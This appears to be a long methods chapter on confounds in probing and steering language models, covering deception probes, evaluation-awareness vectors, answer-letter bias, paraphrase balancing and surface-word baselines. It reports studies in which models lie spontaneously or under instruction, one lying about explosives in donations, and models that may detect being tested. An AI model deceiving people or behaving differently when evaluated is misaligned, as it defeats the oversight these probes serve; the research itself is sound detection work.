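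Recognising the instruction can't explain the whole gap between prompted and unprompted lies, since the detector trained on the original DolusChat, where the prompt doesn't predict the label, shows the same gap. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that the unprompted lies are subtle. In one example, an AI system's lie to a religious leader about explosives in donation shipments uses almost the same words as the truthful answer, and the two scores differ by less than 0.01. Some of the gap may therefore come from how blatant the lies are. Either way, a study should report prompted and unprompted lies separately.

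Unprompted lies are sometimes easier to detect than this. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct some scenarios with an instruction to lie or be honest, and others with only an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on the last token of the instructed prompts reached an AUROC of 0.918 on the spontaneous answers. A probe trained on spontaneous answers reached 0.981 on spontaneous answers and 0.999 on instructed ones. Luikham suggests that the second probe may rely less on features of one setting because its labels come from judging the answers, whereas the first probe's labels come from the prompt.

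More detailed labels transferred poorly. A probe trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty in instructed answers correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

The similarity between the instructed and spontaneous directions depended heavily on token position. For averages over the answer's tokens, their cosines were 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had answered, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. An instruction to lie is already in the text at that point, but an incentive to lie doesn't determine what the model will do. The instructed direction from this position probably encodes much of the instruction itself. Steering with it still raised the average fabrication score in the spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100.

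### Answer letters

In multiple-choice contrasts, the answer letter can correlate with the condition. After Panickssery and colleagues found that activations separated by answer letter, researchers began to treat randomising the letters as standard. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomised whether A or B stood for the behaviour in 40 datasets. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", they randomised those as well.

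The answer letter still affected steering, which worked better in some datasets when the desired answer was A and in others when it was B. For several behaviours, steering moved the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the inputs, and the letter or the choice of "Yes" or "No" often explained much of this variation. Randomising the letters removes their average contribution from the vector, but as Tan and colleagues say, balancing the dataset doesn't make the model respond equally to the vector whichever letter is correct.

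A fixed assignment of letters to labels can distort a vector more directly. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of behaviour that was taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances, with A, B and C assigned to those three labels. Both sides of each contrast showed the same options, and the researchers recorded the activation just before the answer. The correct letter differed between the two sides, so the vector could still include the letter the model was preparing to answer with.

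Gao and colleagues then kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original assignment, steering shifted the scores towards the target by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. Under the five other assignments, the shift towards the original letter was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. When they also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with numbers, and changed the order of the rows, the effect followed the corresponding label and not the row. On a set of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter.

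With more than two options, reversing the order doesn't remove every position preference. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) tested this by adding artificial letter preferences to a model's scores. Combining the original and reversed orders removed a preference that rose or fell steadily from A to D, but a preference for the outer options over the inner ones survived almost entirely. Reversal only swaps A with D and B with C, so if a model adds 1 to the score of whatever is in position A, the two answers that move between A and D each get 0.5 on average and the other two get nothing. Rotating each answer through all four positions gives every answer an average of 0.25.

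*DiSCo* (2026), a framework for measuring cultural preferences, uses this full rotation. With it, the models chose most letters between 20% and 30% of the time. Rotating the answers prevents a preference for a letter from favouring one answer, but it can't remove the preference itself. The nearly even rates, which the paper attributes to the rotation, therefore suggest that these models had weak letter preferences to begin with.

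Even when the answer letters are perfectly balanced, the answers still differ in how likely the model was to choose them. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify correct answers, using either questions where the model preferred the correct answer or questions where it preferred a wrong one. They measured these preferences by averaging over option orders, and always labeled the correct answer as positive. On new questions, probes trained where the model preferred the correct answer beat a baseline that picks the answer with the highest average log-probability in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while probes trained where it preferred a wrong answer did worse than the baseline in all twelve.

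The model's preference also predicted the effect of steering. A fixed vector meant to push the model toward correct answers pushed it toward wrong ones when it had preferred those from the start.

In a contrast between hostile and friendly answers, the model's own preference could be a serious confound, because a chat model will nearly always prefer the friendly answer. The vector may then represent the difference between answers the model would and wouldn't give. The researcher can cross this feature too, by including equal numbers of questions on which the model prefers each kind of answer. If the model rarely prefers the hostile answer, a system prompt that assigns it a hostile character can make it do so more often. As long as both answers to a question follow the same system prompt, the prompt won't differ between the hostile and friendly conditions.

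## Balancing over paraphrases

Crossing works for features that a researcher can list in advance, such as layout or answer letters. Wording is harder to cross, because even one sentence has many features that nobody would think to list. Suppose a researcher puts one of these sentences before each of 200 everyday tasks:

*Fearful:* "Before you start, note that the engineers will erase you tonight."

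*Neutral:* "Before you start, note that the engineers will copy you tonight."

The tasks are identical in both conditions, and the sentences match in length, layout and grammar. But "erase" and "copy" each appear in only one condition, so the difference between them stays in the vector however many tasks the researcher adds. The same is true of "happy" and "sad" in the sentences about chefs. The researcher can fix this by writing each condition in several ways, varying the words while keeping the attitude the same.

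### One wording is a sample of one

Psychologists have the same problem when they use people or names as stimuli. Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, imagine testing whether people with longer first names seem more intelligent. Some participants hear that Fred wrote an essay and others that Mirajoul did. The names differ in apparent ethnicity as well as length, and adding participants cannot separate the two, so the effective sample size is one. Reusing a stimulus is harmless if it appears in both conditions, as the 200 tasks in the fear example do but the two sentences do not.

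Wells and Windschitl also describe a real case in which studies disagreed about whether jurors find child witnesses less credible than adults. Most of the studies had used one child and one adult reading the same script. A later study used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups, and a random eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a random adult, so the earlier studies had mostly compared two individuals rather than two age groups.

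The psycholinguist Herbert Clark made the statistical version of this point in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). The words in an experiment are a sample from a larger population, just as the participants are. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment Clark used, in which people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some of each at random, tests many participants and finds that nouns are significantly easier to spell. Another picks different words and finds that verbs are significantly easier. Both may be right about the words they tested, but neither has learned anything about nouns and verbs in general.

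Ball and colleagues then asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to count how often "mango" appears in a list. With 15 items, it was right 61% of the time when the question came before the list and 89% when a reworded question came after it. Each figure rests on 500 random lists, so the margin of error is at most about 4 points. That margin covers only the variation from the choice of lists, not the much larger difference between the two prompts.

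Clark's paper led psycholinguists to expect results that were significant across items as well as participants, as Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson (1976) used simulations to show that testing only across items or only across participants can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times the intended rate of false positives. Mixed-effects models, which estimate both kinds of variation at once, later became the usual tool. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-evaluates a maths benchmark, presents them as the remedy for language-model research too.

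Barr and colleagues warn that mixed-effects models must let the effect vary, as well as the overall level. In a comparison of language models, the analysis must therefore allow for framings that raise one model's score and lower another's, as well as framings that raise every model's score.

Using more framings per condition reduces the noise that phrasing adds to a difference vector v, but using more tasks does not. If each framing's phrasing shifts the activations at random along some direction with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in v along that direction has a standard deviation of √(2/k), where k is the number of framings per condition. This is 1.41 for one framing, 0.63 for five and 0.32 for 20.

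### Writing and testing the framings

The researcher writes several framings for each condition before looking at any scores. Here are three invented pairs:

| Fearful | Neutral |
| --- | --- |
| "The engineers will erase you tonight." | "The engineers will copy you tonight." |
| "This is your last task. By morning nothing of you will be left." | "This is your first task. By evening nothing in the queue will be left." |
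| "We are wiping your server at midnight and nobody has made a backup." | "We are checking your server at midnight and somebody has made a backup." |

The researcher then puts every framing around the same scenario text. It is worth checking with software that the text is identical, including the line breaks, because Noël (2026) reports in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* that a change in line endings alone reversed the sign of a main result during the project. If the attitude comes from the whole story, as in Keeman's vignettes, there is no separate framing to swap, so the researcher has to paraphrase the story itself.

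If a language model writes the paraphrases, it should rewrite both conditions with the same instructions, or its style will distinguish one condition from the other. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent correct answers, put both correct and incorrect answers through the same five templates, such as "Simply put, [answer]". The choice of template accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the part of the activations that separated correct from incorrect answers. But these templates don't change the wording of the answer itself, so they balance only the opening. A full paraphrase varies much more of the wording but is also more likely to change the meaning.

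Someone therefore has to check the paraphrases. Klein's trouble with negation edits suggests that an automatic check won't catch everything. Readers who aren't told a text's condition can try to identify it and rate how threatening the text is. The ratings matter because a paraphraser may soften threats but leave neutral texts unchanged, which would shrink the attitude gap.

Some framings should be kept out of training. With six framings per condition there are 36 combinations, and holding out one framing from each condition leaves 25 for training. Ten of the remaining 11 pair a held-out framing with one used in training, so only one combination is entirely new. The procedure can be repeated with different held-out framings until every combination has been used as the test.

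The report should give the score for every framing. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, fixes its wordings in advance, including five human-written paraphrases. It gives the median, lowest and highest accuracy over the ordinary wordings, and lists deliberately misleading wordings separately.

Researchers should also say whether they retrained the probe for each framing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* used a game in which Llama-3.1-8B tells an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, with 15 versions of the instruction to deceive. Probes were trained on conversations with the ally and tested on identifying the truth in conversations with the rival. Retraining the probe for each version gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe, trained on one version and tested on the other 14, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the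 single probe 0.986 on the same conversations, so the activations still held the information and the low score came from retraining. The versions differed in strength as well as wording, but retraining can distort comparisons between paraphrases in the same way.

### Thirty-six combinations of framings

To measure how much framing matters in research on evaluation awareness, Noël used six framings to tell the model that someone was evaluating it and six to tell it that it was in ordinary use. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each deployment framing, wrapped identical tasks in both, and computed a difference vector for each of the 36 pairs. The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

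Each vector then had to separate 400 other prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 can mean an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.3. Noël correlated this score with the logarithm of model size. The correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 across the 36 combinations and was positive in 21 of them and negative in 15.

These three combinations all use the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch a trial:

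| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used only the first deployment framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who used only the last would conclude the opposite. But the correlations make the trends look stronger than they are. The −0.82 correlation comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three scores differ by 0.002.

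A correlation over four points could also be noise. Each of the six evaluation framings had a positive slope with some deployment framings and a negative slope with others, but there would be an 83% chance of this if every slope were random and equally likely to be positive or negative. Noël therefore split the test prompts in half 20 times and calculated each combination's slope on both halves. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for the smaller number of prompts. For these four models, the slope depends on the framings and not just on which prompts are in the test.

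The vectors also changed with the framings. Across ten models, vectors from the same pair of framings but different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.375 (an angle of about 68 degrees) for vectors from different pairs. Using only the last token gave much the same result (0.98 and 0.35), so the difference wasn't caused by long framings dominating an average over tokens.

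Noël attributes 27% of the variation in the vectors to what all the framings share, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between vectors with no framing in common. The average cosine is higher, at 0.375, because it includes pairs that share one.

The agreement of 0.9995 between halves of the dataset partly reflects the design. The task text cancels, so even a single task recovered the vector for its framings at a cosine of 0.99. When Noël repeated this with Manek's released questions, which vary in form, a single item reached only 0.14. High agreement between halves may therefore only mean that every item contains the same framing.

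### Similar evidence from steering and deception

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from the same questions with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. Vectors from different types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, while vectors from repeated samples of 200 to 500 questions within one type had similarities above 0.99. Yet all seven types steered Llama-2-7B about equally well on average. Venkatesh and Kurapath also found that quite different vectors had similar effects.

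In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the facts that the model stated, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and the facts explained only 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

Not all of that is due to wording. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 34 pairs to explore different phrasings, but another 23 targeted particular kinds of deception or, as controls, behaviour that wasn't deceptive. Those 23 pairs differ in meaning, so a probe for bluffing may reasonably be expected to do better on bluffs. Noël's framings have the same ambiguity, because an agent in the middle of a job and a chatbot in a private conversation differ in situation as well as wording.

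Natarajan and colleagues also show how much a researcher can raise scores by choosing a framing after seeing the results. The default pair of instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten test sets, and the pair that did best on separate validation data gave 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set from its own results gave 0.797. They take the last figure as a sign that different kinds of deception need different probes, but some of the gain probably comes from choosing pairs by their test results.

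### How many framings a comparison needs

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models account for 0.8% of the variance in Noël's scores. Most of the rest comes from models responding differently to the same framings, so which model scores highest depends on the framing. Agreement between the model rankings from the 36 combinations was 0.066, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

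Noël calculates the consequences with generalizability theory, a branch of statistics for scores that depend on how someone takes the measurement. The reliability of a comparison between models is

R = M / (M + MF/k + MI/n + E/(kn))

R is roughly the expected correlation between two studies of the same models when each study uses its own framings and test items. M is the variance between models after averaging over framings and items. MF is the model-by-framing variance, which is large when a framing raises some models' scores and lowers others'. MI is the corresponding model-by-item variance, and E is the residual. k is the number of framings, and n is the number of separate sets of test items.

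Take invented values of 1 for M, 2 for MF, 0.15 for MI and 0 for E. One framing and one set of items give

R = 1 / (1 + 2 + 0.15) = 0.32

Nine framings give R = 1 / (1 + 2/9 + 0.15) = 0.73. With one framing and unlimited items, R is 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33, because adding items reduces only the 0.15 term. Reaching 0.80, a common target, would take 20 framings with one set of items or 12 with two sets.

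In Noël's data, the model-by-framing variance is 13.4 times the model-by-item variance. With one framing, reliability is 0.018, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. With a single set of items, unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, so no number of framings would be enough to reach 0.80.

Noël's estimate of about nine framings assumes that the models really differ as much as published scores suggest. The published scores for these four models span 0.102, but their scores averaged over framings span only 0.023. Noël also gives a much higher estimate of 56 evaluation framings, from an analysis that treats evaluation and deployment framings as separate sources of variance. For OLMo-2, a family whose sizes differ more in their scores, the formula gives ten without any assumption about published scores. Nine is therefore better read as a minimum.

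Combining framings doesn't produce more independent framings. The 36 combinations contain only 12 texts. Treating the combinations as independent gives a reliability of 0.63 for the whole design, but accounting for the texts they share gives 0.26.

The formula also leaves out framings that raise every model's score equally, because they don't change the ranking. But they do affect claims about a single model, such as "this model's AUROC is 0.7", which are therefore even less reliable.

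Besides the framing, a paper can leave details of its analysis unstated. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published descriptions but differ in which layers and tokens they include, whether they cut long prompts and how they encode line breaks. When Noël included these versions as a source of variance, they accounted for 27.5% of the total, more than any other single source. Paraphrasing doesn't reduce this variance, so a paper has to state these details as well.

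### Reanalysing the claims about model size

Balancing over paraphrases is a natural fit for the two studies that disagree about whether evaluation awareness increases with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that it does, and Manek disputes this. Noël got a range of correlations by changing the framing. Both published correlations fall within that range, and Noël attributes the disagreement to framing.

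The range does show that one framing isn't enough to establish the direction of the trend. But framing probably doesn't explain why these two studies disagree, because both built their vectors from what appears to be the same set of 203 contrasting questions. The models did differ, since the first study left Qwen out of its main analysis and the two studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama. Noël acknowledges that the slopes were therefore never directly comparable.

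Each model gets the score of its best layer, which favours models with more layers, so Noël also checked whether this explains the positive trend. Subtracting the score expected from picking the best layer alone lowered the correlation over the 15 models only from 0.600 to 0.561. However, Noël didn't rerun those models with other framings. The layers and items also seem to be swapped in two released score files, and the sign of a published trend depends on whether they are.

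Manek also claimed that the best layer moves from late to early as models grow. Noël resampled the test items and found that the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median case and 83% in the worst. The scores are nearly equal over many layers, so small changes in the items can change which layer scores highest. The depth may still shift with model size, but the position of a single best layer can't show whether it does.

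The first study excluded Qwen because its small models scored unusually high, possibly from having seen test data in training. Noël found that small Qwen2.5 models outscored large ones under 18 of the 36 combinations. Contamination should affect a model under any framing, so the high scores alone aren't enough to identify the cause. Testing several framings would have been more informative than excluding Qwen.

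### How far these estimates apply

Four models are very few for estimating how much models differ. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested how models' safety scores depend on the surrounding software, calculated a similar reliability from five models. The result was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Noël's figures deserve similar caution, and they do change between families:

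| Model family | Sizes | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

In every family, the score rises with model size under some combinations and falls under others, and the model-by-framing variance is larger than the variance due to the model. OLMo-2 may have a real trend, since its score rises with size under five of the six combinations. Even so, a researcher who used only one framing would get the wrong sign about one time in six.

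Noël also chose six different situations for each condition instead of drawing framings at random from those researchers use. More varied framings produce more model-by-framing variance, and 20 close paraphrases of one sentence would produce less. The estimate of nine therefore applies to framings about as varied as Noël's.

Finally, the results describe a score and don't show whether models represent being tested. A model could have a stable representation of evaluation that these vectors capture badly. The score may add to the instability, because it takes the best of many layers and treats a reversed ranking as a success. The test prompts are also a poor benchmark, since a classifier that sees only their words separates them almost perfectly.

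### What every paraphrase shares

Averaging over framings reduces only what varies between them. Suppose the vector from one pair of framings has three parts at right angles: the attitude (length 1), a surface feature that all the paraphrases share (length 1), and phrasing particular to that pair (length 3). Averaging over k independent pairs leaves the attitude and the shared feature unchanged and divides the squared length of the phrasing part by k.

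| Pairs of framings | Cosine with the attitude | Cosine between two studies' vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The last column is for the case where both studies use paraphrases with the same shared feature. With enough framings, the two studies produce identical vectors, but these represent the shared feature as much as the attitude, so high reliability can't establish that a vector is right.

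All three of Noël's deployment framings in the table of Qwen2.5 scores, for example, deny that anyone is checking. One contains "There is no grader in this loop", another has "Nothing is sampled off for review", and the third describes an exchange that is "not being recorded". Each also tells the model what to do for the user. All three are paired with the same evaluation framing, which does neither and is slightly shorter (57 words against 58, 63 and 70). Averaging the three pairs would leave the denial, the instruction and the length difference in the vector.

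Automatic paraphrasing is especially likely to preserve such features. A model asked to reword "The engineers will erase you tonight" may replace "erase" with "delete", "wipe" or "remove", but every version is still a short warning about engineers and deletion. Using the same paraphraser for both conditions doesn't remove the surface differences between them, because it preserves the neutral condition's features too.

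The researcher has to look for what the framings in each condition have in common and deliberately break the pattern. For fear of deletion, a neutral framing could be "The engineers have cancelled the plan to erase you", which contains the threatening word without the threat. Some fearful framings could leave out every word for deletion and say that tomorrow's schedule has no place for the model, but all of them have to keep the threat itself. When the conditions are evaluation and deployment, an evaluation framing could deny something ("This is not a real customer"), and a deployment framing could describe ordinary use without mentioning graders.

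## Classifiers trained on surface features alone

A researcher who reads a set of fearful framings will probably notice that they all mention deletion, but could easily miss that they have fewer commas than the neutral ones. A simple classifier trained only on surface features of the text, such as its length or which words occur, can search for such differences more thoroughly. If it can identify which condition a text belongs to, a probe trained on the model's activations could do so too without detecting the attitude.

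The method comes from research on natural language inference, where a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to decide this. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on just the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it did significantly better than always giving the most common answer. On the large dataset SNLI, it scored 69.0%, against 34.3% for the most common answer. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which also read the premises, had scored 80.6%.

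The writing process explains the SNLI result. Crowd workers saw an image caption and wrote one sentence, called a hypothesis, for each of the three answers, and their writing habits made the answers easier to predict. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got about 67% accuracy on SNLI from the hypotheses alone and found that negation and vagueness were associated with particular answers. For instance, someone who has to contradict "A man is playing the guitar" can write "Nobody is playing". A person or model that writes fearful and neutral scenarios on request will have such habits too.

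Poliak and colleagues looked for "give-away" words by calculating how often each word comes with each label:

p(label | word) = texts with the word and the label / texts with the word

If "terrified" occurs in 40 scenarios and 39 of them are fearful, p is 0.975. Words that occur only once always get a p of 1, so the researcher should set a minimum count.

### Building the baselines

It is best to build several baselines, because each one can detect only the features it receives.

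| Input | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of tokens | Longer or shorter texts | Everything else |
| Punctuation and layout | Answer options, line breaks, clipped sentences | Vocabulary |
| Word counts | Telltale words | Word order |
| Word pairs, or sequences of 3 to 5 characters | Short phrases, word endings | Synonyms, longer structures |
| Sentence embedding | Topic, style and much of the meaning | Details that the embedding model ignores |

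*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses layout features such as the number of capitalised words, digits and commas, and whether a question ends in a question mark. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) measures prompt length in the model's own tokens, and its larger baseline adds the number of lines and the number of answer options.

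A logistic regression on length can miss a difference in length between conditions, because its predicted probability that a text is fearful can only rise or only fall as length increases. If half the fearful texts are shorter than all the neutral ones and half are longer, its AUROC is 0.5, although length identifies the condition perfectly. Dividing the lengths into bins lets the regression detect this pattern.

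Word-count baselines usually weight each word by how rare it is, a scheme called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency):

weight = count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts with the word)

In a set of 200 scenarios, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of log(200/200) = 0. If "erase" appears once in each of 10 scenarios, it gets log(200/10) = 3.0. Most software adds small constants so that common words keep some weight. A logistic regression then learns how strongly each word indicates one condition, as a probe does with activations.

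The rest of the procedure gives the baseline the same chances as the probe:

1. Use the probe's own training and test splits, with all versions of a scenario on the same side.
2. Take the vocabulary and the word weights from the training texts only.
3. Train one classifier per input and score the held-out texts.
4. Repeat the training with permuted labels.
5. Subtract the best baseline's AUROC from the probe's, and report the gap with its uncertainty.

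When the labels are randomly permuted, the classifier's AUROC should be about 0.5. A clearly higher score suggests a mistake, such as copies of one text in both the training and the test set. With matched pairs, the researcher can permute the labels by swapping fearful and neutral in a random half of the scenarios. Copies of a text have to keep the same label, or the shuffling will hide this mistake. The test can't detect a confound, because permuting the labels breaks their link to the words as well as to the attitude.

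To estimate the uncertainty in the gap between the two AUROCs, the researcher draws scenarios at random with replacement, calculates the gap on that draw, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Both AUROCs are calculated on the same draw because hard scenarios tend to lower both, which makes their errors correlated. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03. If the errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of 0.042, but if they correlate at 0.7, it is only 0.023. A gap of 0.06 is then 2.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.4.

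### An example with harmful requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) followed most of these steps for probes that detect harmful requests. It trained the probes on 450 prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too much. XSTest uses the same alarming words in harmless and harmful prompts, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

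Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping safe prompts with their unsafe counterparts, then trained classifiers on seven groups and tested them on the eighth. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.508, single words 0.679, words plus word pairs 0.680, and character sequences 0.728. The probes scored well above all of these. Tsatsos also tested the probes and the text classifiers, without further training, on 2,474 prompts from other sources, mostly the benchmark OR-Bench. The best text classifier scored 0.640 on these prompts.

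| Model | Probe, XSTest | Gap | Probe, other prompts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 |

For three of the four models, the gap shrank on the new prompts. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but are benign. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, and sees this as partly reproducing a result by Wang and colleagues, whose word-count classifiers performed as well as probes for malicious inputs. The gap therefore depends on both the probe and the test set, so it is worth measuring on more than one test set.

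Tsatsos also notes that a standard interval is too narrow for the eight XSTest results, which aren't independent because any two rounds share six of their seven training groups. For the new prompts, Tsatsos instead computed the interval by resampling them.

### When word counts are nearly enough

XSTest is designed to defeat keyword matching, but most test sets have no such protection. The 400 prompts that Noël and others used to score evaluation-awareness vectors are an extreme case. A classifier given only the counts of 725 words and other tokens separated the "testing" prompts from the "deployment" prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Length alone gave 0.595, and 20 random shuffles of the labels gave a mean of 0.515 with a standard deviation of 0.046.

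The most predictive words for testing include "choice", "choices" and "would", while those for deployment include "write", "message" and "me". This is because the testing prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are requests from real users. Five of the 400 prompts repeat the text of another, but keeping the repeats together lowered the AUROC only from 0.994 to 0.993.

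Noël found the same thing in a set of harmful and harmless instructions that researchers use to study refusal. A classifier trained on word counts again reached 0.993, and one trained on length alone reached 0.799. Checking only length would make the evaluation set look much cleaner than the refusal set, although word counts separate the two classes almost perfectly in both.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the difference vectors' scores, because Noël's word classifier learned from labelled examples of the test set, whereas the vectors came from other prompts. The classifier's score shows that words alone could produce a high score on this test set. To find out whether the word differences in the vectors' training prompts carry over to the test set, a researcher would have to train the word classifier on those prompts, as Tsatsos did.

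The problem also affects better-controlled data. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy, here a model's tendency to give in when a user disputes its answer. They sorted real model replies by whether the model gave in, and removed the longest and shortest conversations until both conditions had the same average length. They also drew the user's objections from one list of ten phrases. Word counts still did almost as well as the probes:

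| Model | Subject of the dispute | Word counts | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | Facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Facts | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.84 | 0.92 |

In Baez and colleagues' examples, Gemma gives in with phrases like "You are absolutely right" and holds its ground with "Okay, I understand you disagree". Such phrases are part of the sycophancy as well as a confound, so balancing would not remove them completely. The smaller gaps could also be noise. Each test set had about 100 conversations, which gives a single AUROC near 0.91 a standard error of roughly 0.03, though they averaged over five random splits.

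*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) used ten emotions instead of two conditions and found a clearer gap between word counts and a probe. A classifier trained on word counts identified the emotion in 54.6% of the test descriptions, and a probe at layer 11 did so in 63.6%. With shuffled labels, accuracy was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A probe trained on the model's token vectors before the first layer, where context has not yet had any effect, scored 54.5%, almost the same as word counts. The later layers therefore added about nine points, and the words alone could account for the rest.

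The gap between a word-count classifier and a probe depends on the concept being probed. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier scored 0.904 for toxicity, where single words are often decisive. For sentiment it scored only 0.83, while a probe transferred from another model scored 0.97. The paper attributes the classifier's lower sentiment score to phrases like "not bad", whose meaning depends on how the words combine.

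### A comparison that left out the words

Nguyen and colleagues had compared one of their probes with simpler classifiers on the same 400 prompts that Noël later examined.

| Classifier | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Random directions | 0.517 |

They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and wasn't just relying on spurious correlations. But the comparison only rules out prompt length and special characters as the whole explanation, not words like "choices". Their reading of the highest- and lowest-scoring prompts also suggests that layout played a role. Prompts that the probe classified as tests often had more structured or formatted elements, and some maths questions from everyday data got test-like scores because they resembled a benchmark.

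The random directions are a weaker control than they seem. A random direction is as likely as its reverse, so the average AUROC of many random directions will be close to 0.5 even if half score 0.6 and half score 0.4. The spread of their scores is more informative than the average. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the layer, out of 80, where the probe had the highest AUROC on this test set, and used that layer for the random directions. A fairer control would also use the best layer for each random direction.

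### Control tasks

A probe can also score highly by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this ability in probes that predict a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

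| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise far more, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer.

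*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag. The real task and the control task therefore differ in more than whether the model represents the answer, so selectivity doesn't measure how much the model knows.

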